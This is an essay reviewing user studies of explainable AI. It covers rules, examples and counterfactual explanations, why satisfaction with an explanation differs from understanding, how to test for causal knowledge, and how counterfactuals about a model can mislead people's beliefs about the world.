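People usually have to learn a system's behaviour from explanations of individual cases. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a made-up system that advised people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. Six factors affected its advice, each with its own threshold. For example, it recommended a lower dose for anyone planning more than 17 minutes of exercise. Forty-five people without diabetes saw 18 cases with a rule, with two similar past cases, or with no explanation. The rule stated when the advice would change, so it was partly a counterfactual.

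On 30 new cases, the people who had seen rules were better at naming the factor that decided the advice, but not significantly better at predicting the advice itself. With only about 15 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Several participants complained that the explanations gave no causal reason, and van der Waa and colleagues concluded that people need more than correlations between inputs and outputs. But each explanation was already a correct causal rule about the model, because the system consisted entirely of these rules. Participants may have wanted a fact about the world, such as why exercise reduces the need for insulin.

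More recently, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested "interval" counterfactuals, which are closer to rules because they give a range for each input instead of a single value. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI system. Each person saw importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation.

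When participants could see the AI's prediction, only the interval group estimated the true prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues call the result clear evidence that intervals are superior. When participants later had to predict the AI's price for new houses on their own, no type of explanation made a significant difference. The intervals may have helped people use a visible prediction without teaching them how the system worked.

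### Liking an explanation is not learning from it

People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor guide to how much they have learned. In the insulin experiment, participants who saw rules felt they understood the system better than those who saw no explanation. But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation (−0.007) with how well people predicted the system's advice.

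Explanations can also make people too willing to follow advice. Van der Waa and colleagues ran a second experiment with 45 other people and a system whose advice was wrong a third of the time. Both rules and examples made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. Byrne writes in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* that counterfactuals can influence whether people choose safe or risky options.

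Preferences seem to depend on what people want to do. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) studied explanations for smart homes, where a resident might wonder why a lamp turned itself on. The 17 participants liked the simpler wording of causal explanations and preferred them when short of time, but preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix the problem. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), people preferred explanations produced by causal reasoning to those produced by rules of thumb, but neither study's result shows that people understood more.

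Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) examined the reasons for such preferences in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, using 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors of satisfaction were whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether people believed it would work, but a false explanation could score highly on both.

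*From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) describes how 24 people used causal graphs alongside written explanations. They based their understanding on the graph and the numbers, and turned to the text when they were unsure of an effect's direction, did not know the mechanism, or saw several competing paths. The study was about causal models in general rather than explanations of machine learning predictions, but it suggests that a causal explanation may work better as a diagram with some text than as either alone.

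### Which tests measure how informative an explanation is

Most of these experiments tested predictions on new cases of the same kind, which is a weak test of causal knowledge. Someone who believes that the bank approves applicants with the postcode and low debt, and nobody else, would still predict 92% of its decisions correctly. On a 40-question test, this person would get only about three fewer answers right than someone who knew the true rule.

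If every postcode entry for the 800 applicants with low debt were changed to its opposite, the person who relies on the postcode would be right about only 10% of the decisions, while the person who knows the true rule would still be right about all of them. Questions about altered cases therefore show much more clearly whether someone has learned a causal rule or just a pattern.

Lage and colleagues asked questions of this kind, but only of people who had rules. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) asked similar questions of people with and without explanations. In one question, participants saw three people who differed only in occupation and had to say which prediction the model would be most confident in. Participants gave better answers with counterfactuals than with no explanation, whether the counterfactuals appeared as a table of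 examples or as a chart of how confidence changes with one input. Le and colleagues did not test causal rules.

Better decisions are valuable, but an explanation can produce them by persuading people as well as by informing them. In the house-price experiment, people tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so an explanation that only persuaded them to follow it would usually have helped. If people had been equally willing to follow the insulin advice, they would have accepted a lot of bad advice.

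Carloni and colleagues describe a proposed standard called "causability", which combines how effectively and efficiently an explanation gives an expert causal understanding, and how satisfying the expert finds it. The experiments are a reason to assess the three separately, because satisfaction can rise when understanding does not.

The best evidence that causal rules are the most informative would come from asking what-if questions of groups that had seen complete rules, scores, patterns or counterfactuals. None of these experiments made that comparison. It would also be worth testing people again after removing the explanations, since people can read a rule off a screen without having learned it.

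### Mistaking the model for the world

People can also learn something false from a true explanation, for example by taking a counterfactual about a model's output as a claim about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this in two experiments with 364 people in total.

Participants imagined a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. One group saw only this prediction, and another also saw counterfactuals for nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. A control group heard nothing about AI. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they expected people with each factor to earn more and whether they would recommend that Tom adopt it to raise his salary.

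In the first experiment, people who saw counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the changes than either of the other groups. But they did not expect the factors to go with higher salaries any more than people who saw only the prediction did. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed their beliefs about causes but not about correlations. The effect was small overall. It was significant for seven of the nine factors, including owning an office plant. It was not significant for getting an advanced degree or changing sector, probably because people already thought these affected pay.

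The effect appeared again in the second experiment, which also tested a remedy. Some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors do not necessarily cause higher salaries. The note made people who saw counterfactuals less willing to recommend the changes, bringing them to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. But people who saw only the prediction were already more willing to recommend the changes than the control group, so the note may not have removed the whole misunderstanding.

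The note could also have been more precise than to describe the explanations as being about correlations, since a correct counterfactual identifies a change that would cause the model's prediction to change. Tom could be told that changing the penthouse entry would change the prediction, but that renting a penthouse might not raise his pay.

This evidence is still thin. Both experiments used the same invented system and the same topic, and they measured the advice people said they would give, not what anyone did. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large when people know less about the topic and have fewer beliefs of their own to rely on. They did not test scores or causal rules, but a rule such as "if someone rents a penthouse, the system predicts a high salary" could lead to the same mistake, especially if the reader forgets the words "the system predicts".
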